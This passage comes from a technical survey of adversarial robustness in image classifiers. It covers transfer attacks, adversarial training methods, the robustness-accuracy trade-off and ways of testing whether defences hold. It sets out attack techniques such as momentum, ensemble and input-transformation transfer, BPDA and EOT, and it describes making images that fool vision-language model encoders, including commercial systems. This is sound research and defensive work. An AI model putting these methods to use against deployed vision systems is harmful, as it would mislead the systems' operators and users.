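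Liu and colleagues ran the first large test on ImageNet, with five networks and 100 images that all five classified correctly. After an untargeted attack on one network, the others classified between 5% and 39% of the altered images correctly. The perturbations were large, however, with a root-mean-square change of about 23 of the 255 brightness steps. When Liu and colleagues kept the change below 2 steps, the attacked network still misclassified the images, but they did not transfer well to the others. In targeted attacks, another network might well misclassify the altered image, but it hardly ever gave the intended label.

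Researchers have since developed well over a hundred methods for improving transfer. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) compared them on 1,000 ImageNet-style images with an epsilon of 16/255, twice the usual CIFAR-10 budget and four times the usual ImageNet one. Most of the attacks used ResNet-50 as the substitute. The targets included vision transformers such as ViT and Swin, which split an image into patches and relate the patches to one another through attention, whereas ResNet-50 relies on convolution. The table gives the share of attacked images that each network misclassified.

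| Attack | ResNet-50 | ViT | Swin | Robust network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 49.2% | 11.9% | 19.4% | 40.0% |
| Iterative FGSM | 99.6% | 7.5% | 15.7% | 39.7% |
| Iterative FGSM with momentum | 99.9% | 14.5% | 28.1% | 40.6% |
| The same, on four substitutes at once | 99.4% | 32.2% | 65.3% | 43.4% |
| OPS | 99.8% | 90.6% | 96.3% | 60.9% |

Iterative FGSM is almost perfect on its own network and transfers worse than a single step. Its many steps fit the perturbation to peculiarities of ResNet-50 that other networks do not share. Momentum reduces the problem by averaging over earlier gradients, so that the search follows directions that persist:

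$$g_{k+1} = \mu\, g_k + \frac{\nabla_x L(x^k, y)}{\|\nabla_x L(x^k, y)\|_1}.$$

Each step then uses the sign of $g_{k+1}$ instead of the sign of the latest gradient. The factor $\mu$ controls how quickly old gradients fade.

Using several substitutes works for a similar reason. The attacker averages their probabilities, logits or losses and attacks the average, which is harder to do by exploiting the quirks of any one network. *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks* (2019) argues that an image that already fools several networks is more likely to fool another. Its strongest attack, made on four ordinary networks, fooled eight defences of the time on an average of 82% of images. Using ensembles, Liu and colleagues were also the first to make a large proportion of targeted images transfer, so that another network gave them the attacker's chosen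 label.

Attackers can also vary the image instead of the network, which takes fewer resources. At each step, the attacker computes the gradient on copies of the image that have been randomly resized, shifted or otherwise altered. Random resizing and padding alone raised the momentum attack's success on ViT from 14.5% to 27.5%. OPS, the strongest method in the benchmark, combines many such transformations with random perturbations. With one convolutional substitute, it beat the plain ensemble of four by a wide margin on both transformers. At this budget, a difference in architecture offers little protection against transfer, although it had looked like a serious barrier.

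The success rates in the robust network's column may include ordinary errors, because Wang and colleagues count every misclassified image as a success, even if the network would have got it wrong without an attack. Three quite different attacks all score about 40%, so most of that figure is probably ordinary error. The 60.9% for OPS does suggest a real effect. In the benchmark, several newer methods also did no better than older ones that the newer papers had left out of their comparisons.

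Targeted transfer remains much less reliable. Of nine attacks that vary the input, the one with the best average result produced its chosen label on 41.5% of images on ViT. Another, which succeeded every time on ResNet-50, succeeded on 0.9% of images on ViT. Against the robust network, eight of the nine succeeded on at most 0.2% of images, while OPS was again the exception, at 45.2%.

### Transfer to vision-language models

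In a large vision-language model, an image encoder turns a picture into a representation, and a language model uses that representation to answer questions about the picture in text. An attacker with no access to the full system can perturb an image so that a publicly available encoder represents it wrongly, in the hope that the target system's encoder will do the same.

Transferring an attack between vision-language models is harder than transferring one between ImageNet classifiers. The networks in the benchmark by Wang and colleagues share a fixed list of a thousand classes, while vision-language models can differ in their encoders, training data and attached language models. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) identifies one obstacle. Many of the parts of an image that a model relies on differ from model to model, so a perturbation aimed at what matters to one encoder may miss what matters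 to another. The parts that correspond to the text are more consistent across models, but earlier attacks did not disrupt them enough. The 2026 method concentrates the perturbation on these parts and disrupts both local details and the representation of the whole image. It consistently improved transfer across a range of models and tasks, including some commercial systems, without querying the target model while generating the images.

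## Training networks on adversarial images

Adversarial training can use any attack from the previous section. The attack alters each batch of training images to fool the network in its current state, and the training algorithm then adjusts the weights so that the network classifies the altered images correctly. Goodfellow and colleagues did this with FGSM in 2014. Mądry and colleagues used PGD instead in 2017, and researchers still train most robust networks with some version of their method.

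### A maximum inside a minimum

Ordinary training looks for weights $\theta$ that make the average loss small. Mądry and colleagues put an attacker inside the average:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in \Delta} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right].$$

The attacker solves the inner maximisation, and the outer minimisation is ordinary training on the images the attacker finds. Min-max problems like this go back to the statistician Abraham Wald, who began studying them in 1939.

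A good enough solution would guarantee that no permitted perturbation changes the network's correct answer. If the inner maximum for an image is below 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2, the correct class's probability stays above one half for every permitted perturbation, so no other class can be more probable. In practice, an attack only estimates the maximum, and the estimate may be too low.

Training also requires the gradient of this maximum with respect to the weights. By Danskin's theorem, it equals the gradient of the ordinary loss at the worst perturbation, with that perturbation held fixed. The training algorithm can therefore search for the worst perturbation, then take a normal gradient step on the perturbed image. The theorem assumes a smooth loss and an exact maximum, but the loss of a ReLU network is not smooth everywhere, and PGD only approximates the maximum. Mądry and colleagues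 used the procedure anyway and found that the loss on adversarial images fell steadily.

Their training loop works as follows:

1. Take a batch of training images, with the usual random crops and flips.
2. Hold the weights fixed. Start each image at a random point within epsilon and run PGD against the current network.
3. Give each altered image its original label.
4. Compute the loss on the altered images and update the weights once to reduce it.
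5. Discard the altered images and go on to the next batch.

The attack has to run again for every batch because each update changes the weights the attack exploits. One random start per image is enough, since each image gets a new start on every pass through the training data.

Adversarial training takes a lot of computation because every attack step needs its own gradient. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, estimate that a training step with a ten-step attack takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

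Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network had an accuracy of 87.3% on clean images and 45.8% on adversarial images. The same architecture reached 95.2% on clean images with ordinary training. Adversarial images did much less damage when the attacker made them on a different network. The robust network classified 86.0% of them correctly when they were made on a standard copy of it, and 64.2% when they were made on a second robust copy.

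### One-step attacks and catastrophic overfitting

Adversarial training lowers the network's loss on the images that the attack finds. It can do this by making the network robust or by making the attack fail, which is easy when the attack is weak. When Mądry and colleagues trained with FGSM at a large epsilon, the network learned to classify FGSM images correctly but had no resistance to PGD. FGSM worked better at a small epsilon, because the loss is then nearly linear over the permitted range and one step finds almost the same image as many steps.

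Because PGD training was slow, researchers tried single-step training again. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, started FGSM from a random point instead of the original image and used several existing techniques for fast training. They reached about 45% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 in six minutes, compared with around 80 hours for the original PGD training. The table shows some of their longer runs, all with an epsilon of 8/255, and gives robust accuracy under PGD with 50 steps and 10 restarts.

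| Attack used in training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step of 8/255 from the original image | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12 |
| The same, stopped early | 71.14% | 38.86% | 8 |
| One step of 10/255 from a random start | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12 |
| One step of 16/255 from a random start | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12 |
| Seven steps (PGD) | 82.46% | 50.69% | 69 |

Wong and colleagues named the failure that produced the two zeros "catastrophic overfitting". The network gains some robustness at first and then loses all of it, often within a single epoch (one pass through the training data).

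*Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) describes one of these collapses in a ResNet-18. Around epoch 23, accuracy under PGD dropped from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. The FGSM figure alone would have looked like a large, sudden improvement. Before the collapse, the average loss under PGD never exceeded 1.05 times the loss under FGSM, so a widening gap between the two is a clear warning. Running PGD on a few held-out images after each epoch is enough to detect the collapse.

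The cause lies in the straight-line approximation behind FGSM. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured how well it held by comparing the gradient at an image with the gradient at a random point within epsilon:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\cos\left(\nabla_x L(x,y),\; \nabla_x L(x+\eta,y)\right)\right].$$

This quantity, gradient alignment, is 1 if the loss is linear across the permitted range and near 0 if the two gradients are unrelated. It fell sharply when the collapse occurred. The loss had become so curved around each image that a single full-length step no longer produced a damaging perturbation, although such perturbations still existed within the budget. Even in a network with only one convolutional layer, a single filter was enough to cause this effect.

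Wong and colleagues thought that random starts helped by making the training images more varied. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by running PGD training with every pixel value changed by exactly $+\varepsilon$ or $-\varepsilon$. Robust accuracy was 50.64%, against 50.48% for normal PGD training, so variety did not matter. They argue that random starts help by making the perturbation shorter. After clipping, a step of 10/255 from a random point changes a value by about 7/255 on average. FGSM with a step of 7/255 and no random start gave 45.35% robust accuracy, almost the same as the 45.60% with random starts.

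Random starts only postpone the problem. In their tests the method survived up to an epsilon of 9/255 and fell to 0% at 10/255. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) found that a random start delayed the collapse from epoch 20 to epoch 70. Several remedies go further:

- GradAlign, from Andriushchenko and Flammarion, adds a penalty for low gradient alignment. It prevented collapse at every epsilon they tried, though PGD training remained somewhat better.
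- N-FGSM, one of the methods listed in *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* (2024), uses stronger noise and omits the clipping.
- *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) switches to PGD for a few batches whenever a collapse begins. The network then recovers, even with plain FGSM and no random start.

Lin (2025), in *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, describes how the collapse reinforces itself. Some one-step adversarial images fail to mislead the network. Training on them distorts the decision boundary further, which produces more such images. Suppressing these images prevented the collapse.

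### Steps, epsilon and network size

Most recent CIFAR-10 recipes use ten PGD steps of size 2/255. In the table above, training with seven steps instead of one took more than five times as long and added less than five points of robust accuracy, so the main benefit of the extra steps is that training is much less likely to collapse.

The epsilon used in training is normally the same as the budget used in testing. Larger budgets are much harder to defend against. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's ResNet-18 had a robust accuracy of about 50% when they trained and tested it with PGD at 8/255, and about 31% at 16/255.

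Robust networks also need to be larger than standard ones. A fairly simple boundary may separate the training images, but a robust network must separate the whole box of permitted perturbations around each image, which takes a more complex boundary. Mądry and colleagues found that very small MNIST networks could learn the digits from ordinary images, but when trained on PGD images they predicted the same class for every input. For CIFAR-10, the researchers made the layers of their ResNet ten times wider.

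### TRADES

PGD training uses only altered images. TRADES, introduced by Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, trains on clean and altered images together and lets the user set the balance. It starts from an exact split of the robust error, the share of images that an attacker can get misclassified:

$$R_{\text{rob}} = R_{\text{nat}} + R_{\text{bdy}}.$$

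$R_{\text{nat}}$ is the ordinary error rate. $R_{\text{bdy}}$, the boundary error, is the share of images that the network classifies correctly but that lie within epsilon of a decision boundary. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network had an ordinary error of 12.7% and a robust error of 54.2%, so boundary error made up most of the robust error, at 41.5%.

Neither error has a useful gradient, so TRADES replaces each with a smooth quantity:

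$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}\left[ L(f(x), y) + \beta \max_{\delta \in \Delta} D\left(f(x), f(x+\delta)\right) \right].$$

The first term is the usual loss on the clean image. The second term uses $D$, usually the Kullback-Leibler divergence, to measure how far apart the network's probabilities for the clean and altered images are. The attack inside the loop therefore searches for the perturbation that changes the output most, regardless of the correct label. It starts from the clean image plus a tiny amount of random noise, because at the clean image itself both $D$ and its gradient are zero.

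Raising $\beta$ moves the boundary away from the images at some cost in clean accuracy. Zhang and colleagues, who write $\beta$ as $1/\lambda$, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a range of values:

| $\beta$ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (20-step PGD) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 2 | 85.22% | 48.22% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

The tradeoff between clean accuracy and robustness worsens as $\beta$ rises. Increasing $\beta$ from 0.1 to 1 added more than four points of robustness for each point of clean accuracy lost, but increasing it from 2 to 5 added less than one.

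With a larger network and a $\beta$ of 6, TRADES reached 56.61% robust accuracy, compared with 47.04% for Mądry and colleagues' network under the same attack. TRADES became the standard loss for later work. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, notes that TRADES can cause gradient masking under some settings, so PGD alone is not a reliable test of a TRADES network.

### Robust overfitting

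Part of the apparent advantage of TRADES came from when training stopped. Long training does not usually make deep networks worse on test images, but Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that it lowers the robust accuracy of adversarially trained networks. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy peaked at 56.8%, shortly after the first scheduled cut in the learning rate at epoch 100, and had fallen to 48.6% by the end of training. The loss on adversarial training images kept improving throughout.

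| Dataset and L-infinity budget | Best robust accuracy during training | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

Robust overfitting is a slower decline than catastrophic overfitting, and it also affects networks trained with PGD and TRADES. It appears as a growing gap between robust accuracy on training images and on test images. Comparing a network's accuracy under FGSM and PGD attacks will not reveal it.

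The remedy is early stopping, which keeps the weights from the epoch with the best robust accuracy. With early stopping, plain PGD training had a robust error of 43.2%, compared with the published figure of 43.4% for TRADES. When Rice and colleagues trained TRADES themselves, its robust error rose from 44.1% at its best to 50.6% at the end of training. They concluded that early stopping could match almost all the improvements over PGD reported for newer training methods. They chose the stopping point using the test images, which makes the results look slightly better than they should, but the published TRADES figure also depended on this kind of choice.

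Weight penalties, data augmentation, smoother learning-rate schedules and larger networks did no better than early stopping. Only additional unlabelled images did better, and only at certain epochs. Lin argues that robust and catastrophic overfitting both arise because networks memorise particular training patterns too thoroughly.

### Extra and synthetic data

The second term of the TRADES loss does not use the correct label, so it can be computed on unlabelled images. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) combines TRADES with robust self-training, in which a standard network labels the unlabelled images and the robust network also learns from those labels.

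Later researchers generated the extra images. Wu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, used 50 million CIFAR-10-style images from a diffusion model, which creates pictures by gradually removing noise. They trained the same vision transformer several times with different proportions of real and generated images:

| Share of generated images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (40-step PGD) |
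|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77.16% | 56.85% |
| 50% | 93.28% | 71.29% |
| 90% | 94.40% | 73.77% |
| 100% | 94.41% | 73.56% |

The network trained only on generated images beat the one trained only on real images by more than 16 points on both measures. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 real training images, and vision transformers overfit easily when data are scarce.

Better images can matter more than a larger number of them. Wu and colleagues list two earlier results for WideResNet-70-16, a large convolutional network. Gowal and colleagues reached a robust accuracy of 66.11% in 2021 with 100 million generated images, and Zekai Wang and colleagues reached 70.69% in 2023 with 50 million from a better diffusion model. Bartoldson and colleagues measured the effect of quality by training networks of eight sizes on images from seven versions of their generators. They fitted the loss with a formula of the form

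$$\text{loss} = \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}} + E,$$

where $N$ is the number of weights, $D$ is the number of training images, and both $B$ and $E$ depend on image quality. Poor images therefore raise the floor $E$, which no amount of data or network size can lower.

Plentiful data may also reduce robust overfitting. Wu and colleagues trained for up to 10,000 epochs without early stopping, and robust accuracy kept rising with longer training.

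### How things stand

In *VanillaBench* (July 2026), Bunzel compared all 186 robust networks then on RobustBench with standard ones. The last two columns show how many percentage points lower the robust networks' clean accuracy is on average.

| Setting | Robust networks | Top entry, clean / robust | Best standard network, clean | Gap to the best standard network | Gap to a standard network of the same or similar design |
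|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 98 | 93.6% / 75.28% | 99.50% | 12.0 | 7.6 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 20 | 95.51% / 87.28% | 99.50% | 7.7 | 3.5 |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity 8/255 | 38 | 75.13% / 44.78% | 96.08% | 29.5 | 17.5 |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | 30 | 78.80% / 62.12% | 91.00% | 17.9 | 8.5 |

All four top entries use the MeanSparse operation. The 75.28% figure belongs to a MeanSparse WideResNet-94-16, and a later attack cut it to 73.10%. The other three figures may be too high for the same reason. The leading CIFAR-10 entry without MeanSparse, at 73.71%, is a network that Bartoldson and colleagues trained on 300 million generated images.

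The gap to the best standard network overstates how much adversarial training lowers standard accuracy, because much of the gap comes from comparing different architectures. The last column is fairer but rough, because for about half the networks Bunzel had no standard accuracy for the exact design and used a related one. It may also understate the drop, since about a quarter of the robust CIFAR-10 networks had extra training data that their standard counterparts lacked. Only two robust networks had higher standard accuracy than their counterparts, both by 0.4 points.

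The entries in Bunzel's comparison end in 2024. Wu and colleagues' largest vision transformer, ViT-L/2, has since reached 95.76% clean accuracy and 74.97% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 (another table in the paper gives 74.94%). Both figures are higher than those of Bartoldson and colleagues' network, although Wu and colleagues used fewer generated images of slightly lower quality. On CIFAR-100, ViT-L/2 reached 82.45% clean accuracy and 44.07% under AutoAttack. It is an ordinary transformer with no added defence, so the problem that lowered the MeanSparse figure does not arise, but 74.97% is still an upper bound on its robust accuracy.

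Transformers also lead on ImageNet, where the top entry is a Swin-L. *EasyRobust* (2025), a training toolkit, compares a small transformer, ViT-S/16, with a ResNet-50 of similar size at 4/255. The transformer's clean accuracy was 1.33 points higher and its robust accuracy was 4.30 points higher.

Further progress on CIFAR-10 through scale alone would probably take a very large amount of computation. Bartoldson and colleagues' best network took more than $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations to train. They estimate that matching human performance with the same methods would take about $10^{30}$ operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of 2024. Their fitted curves level off at a robust accuracy of about 90%, even with unlimited data of perfect quality.

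They also found that people did no better in a small study, where volunteers disagreed with the original label on about 10% of the images that AutoAttack had altered to fool the best network. In one image labelled "horse", people no longer saw a horse. A budget of 8/255 can therefore change what some of these tiny pictures show, so a network that always agreed with people would score about 90%.

### Must robustness cost accuracy?

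Tsipras and colleagues argued in 2018 that robustness and clean accuracy can conflict even in principle, and constructed a toy problem in which robust training necessarily lowers clean accuracy. Zhang and colleagues give a simpler example, in which the more robust of two classifiers is less accurate on clean points. They divide the line from 0 to 1 into strips of width epsilon and label the strips alternately negative and positive. A classifier that labels every strip correctly makes no errors on clean points, but every point is within epsilon of a strip with the opposite label, so an attacker can always change its answer and its robust error is 100%. A classifier that answers "positive" everywhere is wrong half the time with or without an attack, so its robust error is 50%.

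In the toy problem, the conflict arises because the attacker can move a point into a region that truly belongs to the other class. Researchers choose epsilon for images to prevent this. People can classify both the clean photograph and nearly all of its altered versions, so high accuracy on both is possible. About 10% of attacked CIFAR-10 images no longer fit their labels, as in the toy problem, but that is too few to explain a robust accuracy of 74%. Bunzel describes the analysis by Tsipras and colleagues as showing that the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy is inherent, but the argument does not support so strong a claim for natural images at the usual budgets.

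In practice, researchers see a trade-off between robustness and clean accuracy whenever they hold the network and the data fixed, as the TRADES table shows. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) still reports a modest loss of clean accuracy and describes this as common in adversarial training.

More training data improves both clean and robust accuracy. For WideResNet-70-16, going from one million generated images to 50 million better ones, along with other changes in training, raised clean accuracy from 88.57% to 93.25% and robust accuracy from 63.74% to 70.69%. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) likewise found that larger training sets reduced clean and robust error on three image collections. The effect of $\beta$ also changes with 50 million generated images. When Wu and colleagues raised it from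 3 to 6, their smaller transformer lost both 1.28 points of clean accuracy and 0.62 points of robust accuracy.

Hybrid classifiers lose less clean accuracy by combining the outputs of a standard network and a robust one. One of them has a clean accuracy of 95.23%, which is 4.27 points below the best standard network and the smallest gap in Bunzel's main CIFAR-10 comparison. HyperAI's *Adversarial Robustness On Cifar 10* lists a mixed classifier with the same clean accuracy and 68.06% accuracy under AutoAttack. Its robustness is more than five points below that of the best single networks on the leaderboard, so the hybrid still gives up some robustness for its clean accuracy. Wu and colleagues' transformer is more accurate than the hybrid on both clean and attacked images.

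Much of the trade-off therefore comes from limited data and imperfect training, but some of it remains in every network so far. Even the best transformer's clean accuracy is almost four points below that of the best standard network.

### Beyond the trained perturbations

Adversarial training protects mainly against the kind of perturbation used in training. Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, trained at an L-infinity epsilon of 0.3, was at least as accurate at smaller values, but its accuracy dropped sharply just above 0.3.

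Changing the norm can lower accuracy as much. Square Attack reduced the same network's accuracy to 16.7% with an L2 budget of 2.0. Changing all 784 pixels by 0.3 gives a much larger L2 length of 8.4, but the L2 budget lets the attacker concentrate the change in a few pixels. A length of 2.0 is enough to turn four pixels from black to white, while training had never changed any pixel by more than 0.3.

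A network can also overfit to the attack algorithm used in training, as the FGSM failures show. *Does simple trump complex?* (2025) therefore recommends testing with combinations of attacks. Researchers have trained networks against attacks under several norms at once, which extends the protection to those norms.

Worst-case training may also be the wrong goal if the expected disturbances are random. Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026), in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, aim instead to raise the probability that a network withstands a perturbation drawn at random from around the image. They generate several adversarial versions of each image and give version $i$, with loss $L_i$, the weight

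$$w_i = \frac{e^{-cL_i}}{\sum_j e^{-cL_j}},$$

where $c$ is a positive constant. The most damaging versions count least, the reverse of the priority in the min-max formula. This consistently improved robustness to random perturbations, which is a weaker property than resistance to an attacker who searches for the worst one.

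## Testing whether a defence holds

A published robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true figure, so readers have to judge how hard the evaluators tried to lower it. Many evaluators did not try hard enough. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) count more than thirty peer-reviewed defences that later researchers showed to be ineffective. Typically, the original attack had failed because of an obstacle that a better attack could get around.

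### What the claim must state

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) gives as an example of a complete claim 90% accuracy under L-infinity perturbations of up to 0.031 (about 8/255), against an attacker with full white-box access. If a claim leaves out the norm, the budget or the attacker's knowledge, it is either impossible to refute or trivially false. The evaluator has to respect the same limits, so a perturbation of L2 length 2 does not refute a claim of robustness only up to 1.5.

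A defender may keep some information secret, as a cryptographer keeps a key. In their 2019 guidelines, Carlini and colleagues say that the secret must be easy to replace and that an attacker must not be able to work it out from queries. Random noise generated anew for each image meets both conditions. A fixed random vector added to every output fails the second condition, because the attacker can find it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

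Limits on the attacker's computing time are harder to justify. If an attack takes ten seconds on one network and one second on another, Athalye and colleagues do not count the first network as more robust.

### Gradient masking

Gradient masking occurs when a network has adversarial images within the budget but its gradients do not lead an attacker to them. Defensive distillation is an example, because its gradients rounded to zero. Athalye and colleagues describe three forms that result from how designers build a defence.

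Shattered gradients are missing or wrong because some step of the computation has no useful slope. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Raising the value to 0.67 leaves the row unchanged, so the slope is zero, and just above 0.7 the row changes abruptly. The attacker can run the network normally and then, during backpropagation, use the slope of a smooth function that resembles the encoding. This is called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). If a defence cleans up the image first, for instance by JPEG compression, the attacker can often compute slopes as if the cleaning step did nothing, because its output is close to its input.

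Random gradients arise when a defence alters the image or the network differently each time. A gradient computed for one random draw $r$ may be a poor guide to the next. The attacker therefore averages over many draws, a method called expectation over transformation (EOT):

$$\nabla_x \, \mathbb{E}_r\left[L_r(x,y)\right] \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla_x L_{r_i}(x,y).$$

Vanishing or exploding gradients come from very long computations, because backpropagation multiplies the slopes of all the steps together. A hundred steps with a slope of 0.9 shrink the gradient to about 0.00003 of its size, and a hundred with a slope of 1.1 enlarge it almost 14,000 times. PixelDefend, for example, runs a long computation in which a generative model replaces each image with a more probable one nearby before it is classified. The attacker can use BPDA here too, or search only among images that the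 long computation would leave unchanged.

Athalye and colleagues tested nine defences accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), all of which claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven relied on masked gradients. The new attacks defeated six of these completely and one partly. Some of the results:

| Defence | Form of masking | Accuracy in the original tests | Accuracy under the new attack |
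|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | Shattered | 80% | 30% |
| Image transformations, such as rebuilding the picture from patches of clean ones | Shattered and random | Over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Random | 32.8% | 0.0% |
| PixelDefend | Vanishing or exploding | 46% | 9% |

The designers of random resizing had considered an attack over many random choices and dismissed it as computationally impossible. Averaging the gradients was enough.

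The two defences that did not mask gradients were both forms of adversarial training. Athalye and colleagues could not reduce the accuracy of either below what had been claimed. The version from Mądry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy, so adding thermometer encoding to adversarial training had made the network considerably less robust. The encoding's designers had trained the network on images from an attack that the encoding weakened.

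Gradient masking can also occur by accident. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) describes ordinary networks, trained to read marks on ballots, whose predictions became so confident that their gradients rounded to zero.

### Five checks on the attack

Athalye and colleagues list five signs of masking. Each contradicts something that should be true of a working attack:

- **Many steps should beat one.** An iterative attack can correct its course as it goes, so if it does worse than FGSM, it has probably got stuck.
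- **White-box attacks should beat black-box ones.** A white-box attacker can do everything that a black-box attacker can. In the thermometer designers' own tests, images transferred from another network cut accuracy to 67%, while their white-box attack left it at 80%.
- **Accuracy should reach zero when epsilon is very large.** With an epsilon of 1, an attacker may replace the whole picture with one from another class.
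- **Random search should not beat gradients.** If 100,000 random perturbations include one that works and a gradient attack finds none, the gradients are misleading.
- **A larger epsilon should mean more successes.** Every perturbation allowed at 4/255 is also allowed at 8/255. On one of the ballot networks, the attack's success did not rise steadily with epsilon.

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) describes two of these signs in a classifier built from generative models. The classifier's designers had reported that standard attacks could not bring its MNIST accuracy to zero even at an epsilon of 0.5. Tramèr and colleagues then tried a few thousand random perturbations per image, and accuracy fell below 50%. The classifier also used random numbers internally and mislabelled unaltered test images 5% to 10% of the time, so an attacker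 could submit the same image repeatedly until it gave a wrong answer.

Failing a check is strong evidence that the attack is too weak. Passing all five is much weaker evidence that a defence does not depend on masking, though many researchers have treated it as proof. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, studied a defence that adds random noise to a network's weights or activations and passes every check. They trained a ResNet-50 adversarially on 100 ImageNet classes with an epsilon of 4/255. Under ordinary ten-step PGD, its accuracy was 50.94% without the noise and 60.60% with it. When they averaged each gradient over 25 random draws, the noisy network's accuracy fell to 44.50%. Every variant of the defence they tested was less accurate under this attack than the network without noise.

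A better test of the attack is to run it where adversarial examples are known to exist. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) proposes building a two-class classifier on the defended network's features and planting adversarial examples in it. The evaluator then runs the same attack on this classifier. If the attack misses the planted examples, its failure on the original network is little evidence of robustness.

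A defence still needs these tests even if its gradients look meaningful to a person. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) re-examined a network whose gradients closely match human perception and found very little robustness.

### AutoAttack

The checks depend on someone choosing step sizes, losses and restarts sensibly. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, introduced AutoAttack to remove most of those choices. It runs four attacks with fixed settings:

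1. APGD with cross-entropy. APGD, or Auto-PGD, is a version of PGD that sets its own step size. It starts with steps of twice epsilon and checks its progress at intervals. If fewer than three quarters of recent steps have raised the loss, or the best loss has stopped improving, it halves the step and returns to the best image so far.
2. APGD with a different loss, the difference of logits ratio, aimed at nine wrong classes in turn.
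3. FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the label, again trying nine wrong classes.
4. Square Attack, the random search that needs no gradients, with 5,000 queries.

The second attack is there for networks with extreme confidence. Write $f_{(1)}$ and $f_{(3)}$ for the largest and third-largest logits. The untargeted form of the loss is

$$\mathrm{DLR}(x,y) = -\frac{f(x)_y - \max_{i\neq y} f(x)_i}{f(x)_{(1)} - f(x)_{(3)}}.$$

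If the correct class has a logit of 10 and the next two have 7 and 4, the loss is −(10 − 7)/(10 − 4) = −0.5. Multiplying every logit by 100 leaves the loss unchanged, but the gradient of cross-entropy would round to zero. The logit gap used by Carlini and Wagner also avoids softmax, but it scales with the logits, so extreme rescaling could still cause numerical problems.

An image counts as robust only if it survives all four attacks, because two attacks that each break half the images may break different halves and leave none robust. The table shows the accuracy of four CIFAR-10 networks under each attack: the one from Mądry and colleagues, and three later defences from Atzmon, Pang, Xiao and their respective colleagues.

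| Network | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, logit ratio | FAB | Square Attack | All four | Originally reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% | 47.04% |
| Atzmon | 79.67% | 41.16% | 40.73% | 47.99% | 40.22% | 43.17% |
| Pang | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% | 31.4% |
| Xiao | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% | 52.4% |

On the network from Mądry and colleagues, the three gradient attacks give accuracies within half a percentage point of each other and beat the random search, as expected. On the Atzmon network, the cross-entropy attack barely works because almost all the gradients of its loss are zero. On the Xiao network, accuracy under FAB is 79.28%, the same as the clean accuracy, so FAB finds no adversarial examples, and the random search beats every attack that uses gradients. That pattern is a reason to suspect gradient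 masking and look for a stronger attack.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published networks without random components. For all but one, it gave a lower accuracy than the original paper reported, and for 13 the difference exceeded ten points. For the exception, the original evaluation used 180 restarts of 200 steps each and gave an accuracy 0.03 points lower than AutoAttack did. For networks with random components, they averaged each gradient over 20 random draws, and accuracy fell below the reported figure in all nine cases.

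"Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks", which introduced AutoAttack, recommends it as a minimum test for any new defence. AutoAttack's settings suit the defences that existed when they were chosen, and the designer of a later defence can unintentionally defeat the attack by adding a component it handles badly, as happened with MeanSparse.

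### Adaptive attacks

The attacker designs an adaptive attack after the defence is complete, using full knowledge of how it works and staying within the threat model. If the defender then changes the defence, the attacker starts again.

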